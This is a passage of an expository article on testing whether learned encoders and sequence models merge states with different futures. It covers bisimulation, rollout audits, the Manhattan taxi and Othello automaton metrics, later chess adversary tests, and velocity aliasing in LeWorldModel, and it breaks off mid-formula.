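# Testing learned encoders by comparing the futures of states they merge

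## What it means for an encoder to merge two states

In machine learning, an encoder is a trained function that turns a large input, such as a camera image or a record of past images and actions, into a short list of numbers. This list is called a code, representation, embedding or latent state. Many systems that plan or act, such as robots and game-playing programs, use only the code. If the encoder gives two situations the same code, every later part of such a system has to treat them alike, even if they would develop differently.

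Researchers can test for such losses directly by taking two situations that share a code, running both forward under the same actions in the real environment or a simulator, and comparing what happens. A careless version of this test can pass an encoder that has dropped information a planner needs.

### States, observations and codes

The *state* of an environment is everything about it at one moment, visible or not, that affects what happens next. For a cup sliding across a table, the state includes the cup's position, speed and weight, and whether it is upright. The *observation* is what the system receives, such as one camera frame, and it usually contains less information than the state. A sharp still frame shows where the cup is but not how fast it is moving. The *history* is the record of observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu,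 2026) presents these terms in the standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this framework, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, each state determines the probabilities of the observations, and a reward function scores each action in each state for the task.

A *policy* is a rule that maps the available information to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, often by predicting the next code from the current code and an action. Both may take the code as input instead of the history. A planner can then use the world model to try out action sequences before executing any of them.

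A *rollout* runs a system forward from a chosen state under a chosen sequence of actions. A real rollout takes place in the environment or a simulator, and a latent rollout takes place inside the learned model. A latent rollout starts from the encoder's code for the state, so two states with the same code get the same latent future under the same actions, and only real rollouts can show whether their actual futures differ.

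Zhu warns against confusing the state, which belongs to the environment and follows its laws, with the code, which a network computes. The two need not correspond one to one. Two different states that receive the same code form a *merged pair*. Codes are usually vectors of real numbers, which rarely match exactly, so in practice "the same" means closer than a stated tolerance. A merged pair is a *diverging pair* if at least one sequence of actions, applied to both states, leads to different futures.

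### When a merge helps and when it harms

An encoder is useful mainly because it merges states. Two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper pose the same problem to a robot that has to reach the door. If the encoder gives both rooms the same code, whatever the robot learns in one carries over to the other. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give the example of a self-driving car, which must track traffic lights but doesn't need the positions of leaves on nearby trees. A model that learns by reconstructing the image is trained to reproduce the leaves as accurately as the lights. Keeping too much detail also hurts performance at test time. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, took a world model built on a general-purpose image encoder and changed the background of a simple maze. The model did much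 worse at reaching the goal, though the maze itself worked as before.

If an encoder φ merges two states, so that φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then a policy π that reads only codes must have π(a | x₁) = π(a | x₂) for every action a (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Merging two states therefore does harm when they require different actions, even if their values are equal. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives a small example in which two states have exactly the same optimal value, but the best action is a in one and b in the other. An encoder trained only to predict value could merge them without any error, and then no policy that reads the shared code would be optimal in both.

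A bad merge also damages prediction, though less obviously. Allen and colleagues describe a deterministic system with four states and two actions, in which the encoder merges two of the states into one code, B. If an agent acts at random, one action at B seems to lead to code A half the time. But if the agent reached B from A by the other action, the first action always leads back to A. The merge therefore makes a deterministic system look random, with odds that depend on the past. Remembering a few recent steps doesn't fix this, because the agent can repeat one action at B any number of times, and the result of switching actions still depends on where it was before the repetitions.

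How much an encoder can merge depends on the actions the planner chooses between. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) compares two drivers. One plans turn by turn and has to know the current lane, because whether a left turn will succeed depends on it. The other chooses whole journeys, such as "drive to the grocery store", and needs only a rough position in the city, since the skill of driving handles lanes and speed.

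### Bisimulation

The standard criterion for a safe merge is *bisimulation*. It came from concurrency theory, and Castro credits Givan, Dean and Greig with adapting it to decision processes in 2003. (Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had already published an algorithm that groups states to get a smaller problem and solves that one instead.) Divide all the states into groups. The division is a bisimulation relation if, whenever s and t fall in the same group,

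R(s, a) = R(t, a) for every action a, and

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every action a and every group C.

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing in group C. Two states are *bisimilar* if some such division puts them in the same group. The second condition concerns groups, so s and t may lead to different successors as long as those successors are equivalent. Castro illustrates this with a grid and an exact copy of it stacked on top, where each move has a 50% chance of switching levels. The copy doubles the number of states, but each cell is bisimilar to its twin, so an encoder can drop the level without loss.

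Many divisions meet the definition, including the trivial one that puts every state in its own group, so the useful one is the coarsest. Its groups can replace the states with no loss of optimal control. When the system cannot observe the state, Freed and colleagues apply the same definition to histories. Under every action, equivalent histories must give the same rewards and the same probabilities over groups of next histories.

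Whether two states can be merged depends heavily on the reward. If every action earned zero in every state, a single group holding all the states would meet both conditions, and an encoder that output a constant would be faultless by this standard. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes that encoders trained on bisimulation mostly keep the features that the given reward depends on, which suits a known task much better than an unknown later one. The features they drop can also matter for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the system needs to choose between safe actions.

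Probabilities estimated from data are almost never exactly equal, so researchers often use a graded bisimulation distance, which also gives bounds on error. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trained deep encoders to make distances between codes match the bisimulation distance.

Castro had a different complaint about the definition, which is its pessimism. It compares states under every action, including absurd ones that no sensible policy would take. *On-policy bisimulation* compares them only under one policy π. It first averages over the actions that π takes:

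Rπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a) and Pπ(C | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(C | s, a).

On-policy bisimulation requires that Rπ(s) = Rπ(t), and that Pπ(C | s) = Pπ(C | t) for every group C. Unlike the full version, it does not require the two states to respond alike to the same action. Allen and colleagues judge the full version too strong for many purposes and the on-policy version too weak, because the on-policy comparison holds only for the current policy, which changes throughout learning. Two states that are bisimilar in the full sense can still differ on-policy if π acts well in one and badly in the other, so the on-policy version is not simply a looser form of the full one.

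For an audit, the choice is fairly clear. A planner evaluates actions that the current policy would not take, so its encoder must distinguish states whose futures differ under those actions.

### Aliasing, merging and collapse

In *observation aliasing*, two states get the same code because they produce the same observation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, render scenes with the same positions and opposite velocities, and the frames are identical pixel for pixel. No encoder of that single frame can separate the states, so separating them requires another sensor or a longer history. Aliasing can also hurt performance. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) made the local views in a maze less and less informative, and every method got worse. With the least informative views, the best method succeeded in 66%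 of trials and a recurrent model trained on reconstruction in 38%.

*Encoder merging* occurs when an encoder gives different observations the same code, losing the information that distinguishes them. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) isolates this effect in an example where two actions from one state produce two distinguishable images, and the encoder gives both images the same code. A world model can predict that code perfectly, so the latent prediction error (the distance between the predicted code and the code of the real next observation) is zero. But nobody can tell from the codes which action was taken, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the two.

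Comparing the exact inputs that the encoder received distinguishes these cases. If the inputs match after all cropping and rescaling, something before the encoder merged the states. For an encoder that reads histories, the comparison should use whole histories instead of single frames.

In *representation collapse*, which is much cruder than either, the encoder gives nearly all inputs the same code. This is a constant risk in systems that learn by predicting their own codes because, as Zhu points out, an encoder that always outputs the constant c makes the next code perfectly predictable but gives a planner no information. Designers therefore add something to the training to keep codes spread out. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for instance, pushes the overall distribution of codes towards a Gaussian. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses "collapse" more broadly, for any case where distinct observations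 get nearly identical codes. The narrower sense is more useful for an audit because the spread of the codes immediately reveals total collapse but not a single bad merge.

An encoder can spread out its codes and still merge states it should keep apart. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, tested three common safeguards against collapse on a simulated cup that slides when pushed gently and tips over when pushed hard. All three avoided collapse, and two spread the codes almost evenly over the available dimensions. Yet in two-dimensional plots, the codes of tipped cups were mixed with those of upright ones. The plots alone are weak evidence, because points that are apart in the full space can overlap in a projection. The planning results are stronger evidence. With goals forty steps away, planning with these encoders failed in 38 to 52% of trials, mostly through irreversible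 events.

### The steps of an audit

A rollout audit tests one merged pair at a time.

1. Find two states that differ and whose codes agree within the tolerance.
2. Restore both states in the environment or simulator, hidden variables included.
3. Apply the same sequence of actions to each.
4. Compare what really happens to the two.
5. Repeat the run from each state, and check that the gap between the two states exceeds the gap between repeats of one state.

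Restoring a state requires either a simulator that can save and reload everything or a faithful replay of the actions that led there. If the restoration resets the cup's position but not its speed, two states that differ only in the cup's speed will wrongly appear to match.

The comparison in step 4 should use quantities from the environment, not codes alone, because an encoder that merges two states may also merge their successors, even when those differ. Someone also has to decide which quantities matter. Two rooms with different wallpaper will still have different wallpaper after any sequence of actions, so an audit that compared raw images would report harmless merges like this one as divergences.

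Comparing only rewards can miss a difference between two states that recording the states reached would expose. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares bisimulation with *trace equivalence*, under which two states are equivalent if every action sequence gives them the same probabilities over sequences of observations. The two notions can differ, and how they relate depends on what is observable. Suppose action a takes state s to u or v with equal probability. In u, action b gives a reward of 1 and action c gives none, while in v the rewards are reversed. From state t, action a leads to w, where b and c each give a reward of 1 half of the time. Any fixed sequence of actions earns the same rewards with the same probabilities from s as from t. But an agent that can see whether it has landed in u or v can earn 1 every time from s, and only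 half of the time from t.

Step 5 needs only one rollout per state in a deterministic simulator, because repeated rollouts are identical. In other environments, it needs several. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) pair identical phone screens that have different hidden states. They replayed 25 of their pairs three times on each side, and all 150 executions gave the expected outcome, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences they report.

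A confirmed gap proves that the two states diverge, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they never do, since another action sequence might have separated them.

### An encoder that squares its input

A toy example shows why the actions have to match. The state is a whole number s, the action a is +1 or −1, and the next state is s′ = s + a. The observation is s itself, and the encoder outputs s², so states 1 and −1 share the code 1. This is encoder merging because the observations differ. The encoder is far from collapse because it uses infinitely many codes.

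| State | Code | Action | Next state | Next code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Under action +1 the two states reach 2 and 0, with codes 4 and 0. Nothing here is random, so a single matched rollout is enough to show the divergence. The gap between the codes grows with longer rollouts, although the states stay 2 apart. After k steps of +1 the states are k + 1 and k − 1, and their codes differ by (k + 1)² − (k − 1)² = 4k.

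Whether the merge does harm depends on the task. If any action taken in state 0 earns a reward of 1 and all other actions earn nothing, the best action is −1 in state 1 and +1 in state −1. A policy that sees only the code 1 and picks +1 with probability p reaches 0 in one step with probability 1 − p from state 1 and p from state −1. If the two states are equally common, its average chance of reaching 0 in one step is one half for every p, whereas a policy that reads s can do so every time. Grouping states by code is also not a bisimulation, because the action +1 takes state 1 to the group {2, −2} and state −1 to the group {0}.

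Now let the policy choose +1 or −1 with equal probability. From both state 1 and state −1, the next code is 0 or 4, with probability one half each. The immediate rewards also agree, and the same holds for every pair s and −s, so the grouping that fails full bisimulation passes the on-policy version. An auditor who collected random rollouts from both states, each with its own actions, and compared the distributions of next codes would find nothing wrong with the merge. Two runs, one from each state, would have different next codes half of the time, but so would two runs from the same state, so the difference would correctly count as noise under step 5.

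If the auditor draws one random action and applies it to both states, the next codes differ by 4 every time, so the randomness of the actions does not cause the difference.

Some published methods compare states without matching actions. Toso and colleagues draw the two actions independently from stored trajectories when they train their encoder, and explain that this fits the on-policy definition and makes the training comparisons more varied. That may be a reasonable way to train, but it would miss the fault if used to audit the squaring encoder. Castro, who estimates the full version from samples, requires the same action on both sides of every pair.

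When actions are matched by label, whether two states behave identically depends on how the actions are named. If the actions are renamed "towards zero" and "away from zero", states 1 and −1 behave identically, because in both states the first action leads to code 0 and the second to code 4. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives a similar example from walking, where "advance the free leg" is a command to the right or left leg depending on which foot is planted. With the new names, the squaring encoder merges exactly the states it should, provided that another component still reads the sign of s and turns "towards zero" into the right step.

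## Taxi routes in Manhattan and the continuations that separate two states

The squaring encoder is easy to audit because its formula shows which states share a code. A trained sequence model is harder to audit because the auditor has to choose a tolerance for matching its codes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by comparing continuations instead of codes. It adds the same continuation to two histories and compares what the model allows with what is really possible.

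Their models were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens*, which can be words, chess moves or turns at a junction, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The sequence so far is the history, and the vector in the network's last layer is the code. In these experiments the sequence gives the starting point and every action since, so the history always determines the current state. This rules out observation aliasing, so any confusion between two states comes from the model rather than from its input.

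### What can follow a state

A *deterministic finite automaton* has a finite number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token. Forbidden moves lead to a dead-end state, and a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. On a street map, driving north where no street leads north would be a forbidden move.

Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which dates from the late 1950s, a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, so for any two states, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, and merging them always produces a diverging pair. The automaton is deterministic, so bisimulation and trace equivalence coincide here (with validity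 in place of reward), and comparing valid continuations is enough.

The theorem guarantees that a separating continuation exists, but not that it is short. Write L(q) for the set of valid continuations from state q. For a pair of states q₁ and q₂, Vafa and colleagues define two sets:

- The *interior* is L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂), the continuations that are valid from both states.
- The *boundary* contains the continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, each cut off at the first token that makes a difference. Without its last token, a boundary sequence lies in the interior.

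Boundary sequences are therefore minimal, but they can differ in length. The boundary also depends on the order of the two states. If every sequence valid from q₁ is also valid from q₂, the boundary from q₁ to q₂ is empty, and only the boundary from q₂ to q₁ separates them.

### A game in which almost every move is legal

*Cumulative Connect-4* is a simplified version of the children's game. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows, and keep playing until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

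A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, has no information about the board and merges all the states. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, and it is full at only one of those 1,001 counts. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ of the states, or about 99.3%, so every move is legal in those states. A *next-token test*, which measures how often a model's top prediction is legal, would give this useless model a score above 99%.

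Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence in their boundary has length 4. Since only full columns are forbidden, those four disks must all go into one column, which has three free spaces on one board and more on the other. Other boundary sequences fill different columns first and can be up to 30 moves long. The paper puts the number of 29-move sequences that fail to separate the boards at about 8.8 × 10²⁷, which must be a slip, because seven columns allow only 7²⁹, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴, sequences of that length. The argument doesn't depend on this figure. The first 29 moves of a 30-move boundary sequence fail to separate the boards in any order, because only the total for each column matters.

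The next-token test is valid in principle, since Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every possible history. But a model can score almost perfectly on the test and still be far from recovering the automaton, as the Connect-4 example shows.

### Scoring merges and splits

A trained model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so deciding which continuations it allows requires a threshold. Vafa and colleagues say that a model *accepts* a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above ε, which is 0.01 in their main experiments.

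Let s₁ and s₂ be histories that lead to states q₁ and q₂. Write B for the true boundary between the states, Lₘ(s) for the continuations that the model accepts after history s, and Bₘ for the model's own boundary, built from Lₘ(s₁) and Lₘ(s₂) in the same way. The two basic scores are

boundary recall = |B ∩ (Lₘ(s₁) \ Lₘ(s₂))| / |B|, and

boundary precision = |Bₘ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ|,

where the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

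The *distinction* metric applies both scores to histories that lead to different states. The *compression* metric uses two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between these histories is empty, so the pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

A distinction error is a harmful merge, in which the model treats two states alike although their futures differ. A compression error is a split, in which the model treats one state as two depending on the history that led to it. A split doesn't hide a difference from a planner, but the same continuations are valid after both histories, so a model that accepts different ones must be wrong after at least one of them.

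Neither metric is much use alone. The Connect-4 model that always outputs 1/7 has a recall of zero for every pair of different boards, but its compression score would be 1 because its output is the same for every history. A collapsed encoder would also have a compression score of 1.

The boundaries for a whole city are too large to list, so the researchers sampled. To test compression, they drew 30 complete continuations from the model after one history, and failed the pair if the probability of any token in them was at or below the threshold after the other history. To test recall, they searched for real differences among five-token continuations.

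### Finding a way across Manhattan

The taxi data come from real pickup and dropoff points in 2014. Vafa and colleagues matched these to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned each ride into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

A separate transformer was trained on each of three sets of routes through Manhattan. The first set contains the shortest route for each taxi ride (2.9 million sequences). The second contains the shortest routes recomputed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic (31 million). The third contains random walks through the city (91 million).

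The models were excellent by the usual standards. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's code, could usually recover the current intersection.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
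|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe for the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
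| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The low recall of the first two models is weaker evidence that they merge states than it seems. A model trained only on shortest paths learns to give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so the turn falls below the threshold and counts as rejected, just as if the street didn't exist. Even a perfect predictor of the training data would lose recall this way without merging any states.

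The detours are better evidence, because they test only whether the car arrives by real streets. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. When that probability was 1%, the shortest-paths model's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of the trips would have included a detour, and about a third failed. A single detour seems usually to have been enough to make a trip fail.

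Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when they could not explain a route otherwise. Even the random-walk model's map had streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass above others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So the model's mistakes were not just occasional errors on top of a correct map.

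The model trained on random walks performed best by a wide margin, even though random walks make poor taxi routes. Size doesn't explain this, because the model trained on noisy shortest paths also had 1.5 billion parameters and did no better than the much smaller one trained on plain shortest paths. The random walks provided more data, but they also reached each intersection in far more ways. The random-walk model still failed on compression half of the time, which only longer continuations revealed. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared single next turns.

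### Othello and seating puzzles

The board game Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games, which had done about equally well on next-token tests and probes. The synthetic-games model scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When they replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, the synthetic-games model completed 97% of games legally and the championship model completed 5%.

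The researchers also gave seating puzzles to eight large language models. Three people sit in three seats, each statement rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. Since the researchers couldn't get token probabilities, they asked the models in words whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Across all eight models, the highest compression score was 0.53 and the highest distinction recall was 0.57.

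These puzzle scores are now mainly of historical interest because all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Later tests

Two groups have since repeated the taxi experiment. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes over the data, because they found that the original's single pass was not enough. Its compression score was 0.65 instead of 0.50, and with 75% detours it completed 85% of its routes instead of 74%, so part of the original weakness probably came from stopping too early. They also added a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next code from its current code and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and route completion with the same detours to 95%.

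However, the two measures don't rise and fall together. In the same experiments, a model trained to predict several tokens at once also completed 95% of detoured routes, with a compression score of only 0.64. Another multi-token method scored 0.32 on compression and still completed 87%. Splitting a state seems to harm navigation little as long as the model finds a legal continuation from each half.

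The failure on shortest paths has been harder to fix. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a model on those routes for 30 passes and got a compression score of 0.11 and a distinction recall of 0.21, almost the same as in 2024. None of their four alternative training methods raised compression above 0.14 or recall above 0.213.

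*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested which Othello boards a model merges by training it further on many small datasets, each of which labelled every board 0 or 1 at random. If a model keeps predicting the same label for two boards, whatever the labelling, it is treating them as one. Different boards got more similar predictions if they had the same legal next moves, in all five types of network tested. A model trained to output the board itself often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Merging boards that share legal next moves doesn't hurt next-move prediction, but it causes errors several moves later. This is the Connect-4 problem in a trained network.

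Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ran a stricter test with chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 transformers and had an adversary play White against each, choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets had made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 was free of errors. One model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the adversary. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in a little under 40% of games that started from familiar openings and in 86% of those that started after 60 random legal moves.

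That result weakens the favorable finding on random training data, because a distinction recall of 1.00 on sampled pairs of states, like that of the random-walk taxi model, doesn't exclude failures that a deliberate search would find. Balogh and Jelasity also tried the harshest kind of detour from the 2024 paper, the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability. In most cases it was no more effective than a random move.

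Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the complete position after every move, so the state did not have to be inferred from legal moves. On ordinary human games, nearly all the differences between architectures disappeared by about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, differences remained at about 43 million, the largest size they tried. Human games visit only a small part of the state space, so a model can do well on them with shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

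Large language models have improved a great deal since the seating puzzles, but they still do badly on long inputs. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write out the chess position after a list of moves. They compared its answer with the true position by checking whether four-move continuations from one were legal from the other. The average score fell from about 0.6 for games cut off after 5 moves to 0.015 for games of 50 moves. Comparing continuations is more informative here than counting correct squares, because a position with a missing king can have over 98% of its squares right even though chess can't be played without a king.

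The most recent evidence comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which tested four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on long lists of changes to variables. The models did well when each change set a variable to a stated value. When a change depended on the variable's old value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These inputs are much longer than the 2024 puzzles, but the failure is of the same general kind, since the model loses track of a state that its input fully determines.

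### How much the method can show

Vafa and colleagues name the need for a known finite automaton as their main limitation. Some later methods don't need a full automaton. The chess adversary of Balogh and Jelasity requires only a list of the legal moves after any history, so it would work for rules too complex for a finite automaton. But someone still has to supply the rules. Nobody has an automaton for what a robot's camera sees, and a robot can attempt almost any movement in almost any state, so checking which continuations are valid would distinguish few states. A simulator can replace the automaton, but the auditor then has to compare what happens after each continuation rather than which continuations are allowed.

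The acceptance threshold is a more serious weakness, and Balogh and Jelasity criticise it as ad hoc. Suppose a model gives some turn a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another that leads to the same state. The two predictions are practically identical, but with a threshold of 0.01 the pair fails the compression test. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds. For the random-walk model, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79 (on a smaller sample than in the table) and left distinction recall at 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. They conclude that no threshold makes the model's map coherent. That is fair, but the model looks far better with scores of 0.79 and 0.97 than it does in the headline figures. The verdict on the shortest-paths model is firmer because its recall never rose above 0.29.

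The biggest difficulty for an audit of encoders is that all these scores measure outputs. A model can encode two states differently and still treat them alike when it predicts. The taxi probes suggest this happens, since they could read the current intersection from the shortest-paths model's code 91% of the time. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity used probes to read the whole board from the code. When an attack on the probe forced models trained on the largest datasets to play illegal moves, fewer than one in five of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. So the code usually contained enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. A new planner trained on the same code might do better.

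Codes can also become more similar without much change in the outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity between the codes of two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Their best method raised the average from 0.69 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Plain multi-token training with predictions eight tokens ahead raised similarity to 0.82 but lowered distinction recall from 0.21 to 0.18, so bringing together codes for the same state may also have blurred the differences between codes for some different states.

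In other cases, the information does seem to be missing from the code. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers to follow a sequence of shuffles. In one task, the shuffles could put four objects into 12 orders, which fall into three classes of four. Late in the sequence, the model named the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact order only 24.98% of the time, which is what guessing within the class would give. Simple probes found the class in the models' codes but were close to chance at finding the exact order within it. An auditor who compares exact orders sees such a merge immediately, but one who checks only the class will miss it whatever shuffles follow, because any shuffle takes two orders in the same class to two orders that again share a class.

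## Two objects with opposite velocities in the same video frame

The taxi and chess models received every move since the start, so their input always determined the state. A single camera frame usually doesn't determine the state, because it shows no motion. *Frozen in a Frame*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses this fact to audit joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are world models that predict the codes of future observations instead of their pixels.

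### How LeWorldModel works

The main subject of the audit is LeWM, the model introduced in *LeWorldModel*. It has about 15 million parameters and two parts. The encoder turns one frame into a code of 192 numbers. The predictor, a transformer, takes recent codes and actions and outputs a prediction of the next code. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

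where zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's code for the real next frame and ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted code. SIGReg is the safeguard against collapse. It projects a batch of codes Z onto about a thousand random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

LeWM needs a picture of the goal to plan. It encodes the picture, rolls 300 candidate action sequences forward in latent space and keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal's code. It then samples new candidates around those and repeats this up to 30 times. On PushT, a benchmark in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position, this method succeeds in 96% of trials.

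The PushT predictor receives the codes of three frames, but the encoder processes one frame at a time. The predictor's target code and the goal's code are therefore each computed from a single frame.

### Why one frame cannot carry velocity

Write q for the positions and angles of everything in the scene, and q̇ for their velocities. Zhang and colleagues assume that the renderer draws each frame from q alone, without motion blur, so that the observation is o = g(q). They also assume that the encoder E reads one frame at a time. It follows that

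z = E(g(q)) = h(q).

The code is a function of position, so two states with the same position q and different velocities must have the same code, regardless of the network or its training. This is called observation aliasing, and the same argument applies to anything else the pixels don't show, such as the weight of a block.

A code can still help in guessing velocity. If the cars in a dataset always slow down at one corner, a picture of a car at that corner is a clue to its speed. But once q is known, the code adds no information about q̇. This is trivially true when position determines velocity, as it does for a toy train that always passes each point of its track in the same direction at the same speed.

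This explains how a probe can seem to read velocity from a still frame. *LeWorldModel* used non-linear probes to estimate the joint velocities of a simulated robot arm in the Cube benchmark. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.39 for LeWM's code and 0.85 for the code of DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen general-purpose image encoder. A still image does not show velocity, so the probes must have used something else. A scripted controller produced the data, and it probably moves the arm at similar speeds whenever the arm is in similar positions, which would let a probe estimate velocity from position.

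The shared code also limits prediction. Under squared error the best prediction is the mean, so the best predictor that receives only the current code and action is

pred*(z, a) = E[zₜ₊₁ | zₜ = z, aₜ = a].

A model that predicts the next state from a code averages over all the velocities that occur with that code. Suppose the code is just the position of a ball, and a ball at position 0 moves left or right equally often, at 2 cm per step. Its next position is −2 or +2 cm, and the best prediction is 0. The model therefore predicts that the ball stays at 0, although it always moves away.

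A single goal image also leaves out velocity. If a planner measures success by the distance to that image's code, a ball that stops at the target and a ball that flies through it get the same score, because both match the image at that moment. Giving the predictor more frames doesn't fix this, since the goal is still a single image.

### The paired test

Zhang and colleagues check these claims with a rollout audit that they call a kill experiment. They set up two states at the same position q, one with velocity v and the other with velocity −v, render both, and confirm that the two frames match pixel for pixel. They then run both states forward in the real simulator and in the model, with every action set to zero, and compare how far the two branches separate in each. Since the actions match, only the difference in initial velocity can make the real branches separate.

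Let D be the difference between the positions that the two real branches reach, and D̂ the difference between the positions decoded from the model's two branches. The test has two scores:

- The *branch-separation ratio* is |D̂| / |D|. A ratio of 1 means that the gap has the right size, and 0 means that the model treats the two states as one.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model's branches separate in the right direction. Guessing gives 0.5.

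A predictor that reads three frames also needs two earlier frames for each branch. To create them, the researchers start from q with the velocity flipped, run the simulator forward, and play the frames in reverse order. This method requires time-reversible physics. With friction, an object loses speed on the way to q, but the reversed frames would show it gaining speed, so the model would receive a physically impossible history.

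A model that reads only one frame gets the same input for both members of a pair, so its two rollouts are identical regardless of how well it was trained. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of exactly zero in six combinations of environment and network, and treat this as their most repeated evidence, but it only confirms that they built the pairs correctly. The informative results come from models that could have used earlier frames.

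### A benchmark in which nothing coasts

LeWM's official PushT checkpoint (the trained weights its developers released) is one of these models, because its predictor reads three frames. Its separation ratio was 0.0087 and its sign accuracy was 0.475. After six seconds, the real branches were more than 230 pixels apart, so a ratio of 0.0087 means the model's branches were only about 2 pixels apart.

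That looks like total failure, but the model had never had a reason to learn what the test requires. At every small time step Δt, the PushT simulator changes the block's velocity by the rule

v ← v · d^Δt.

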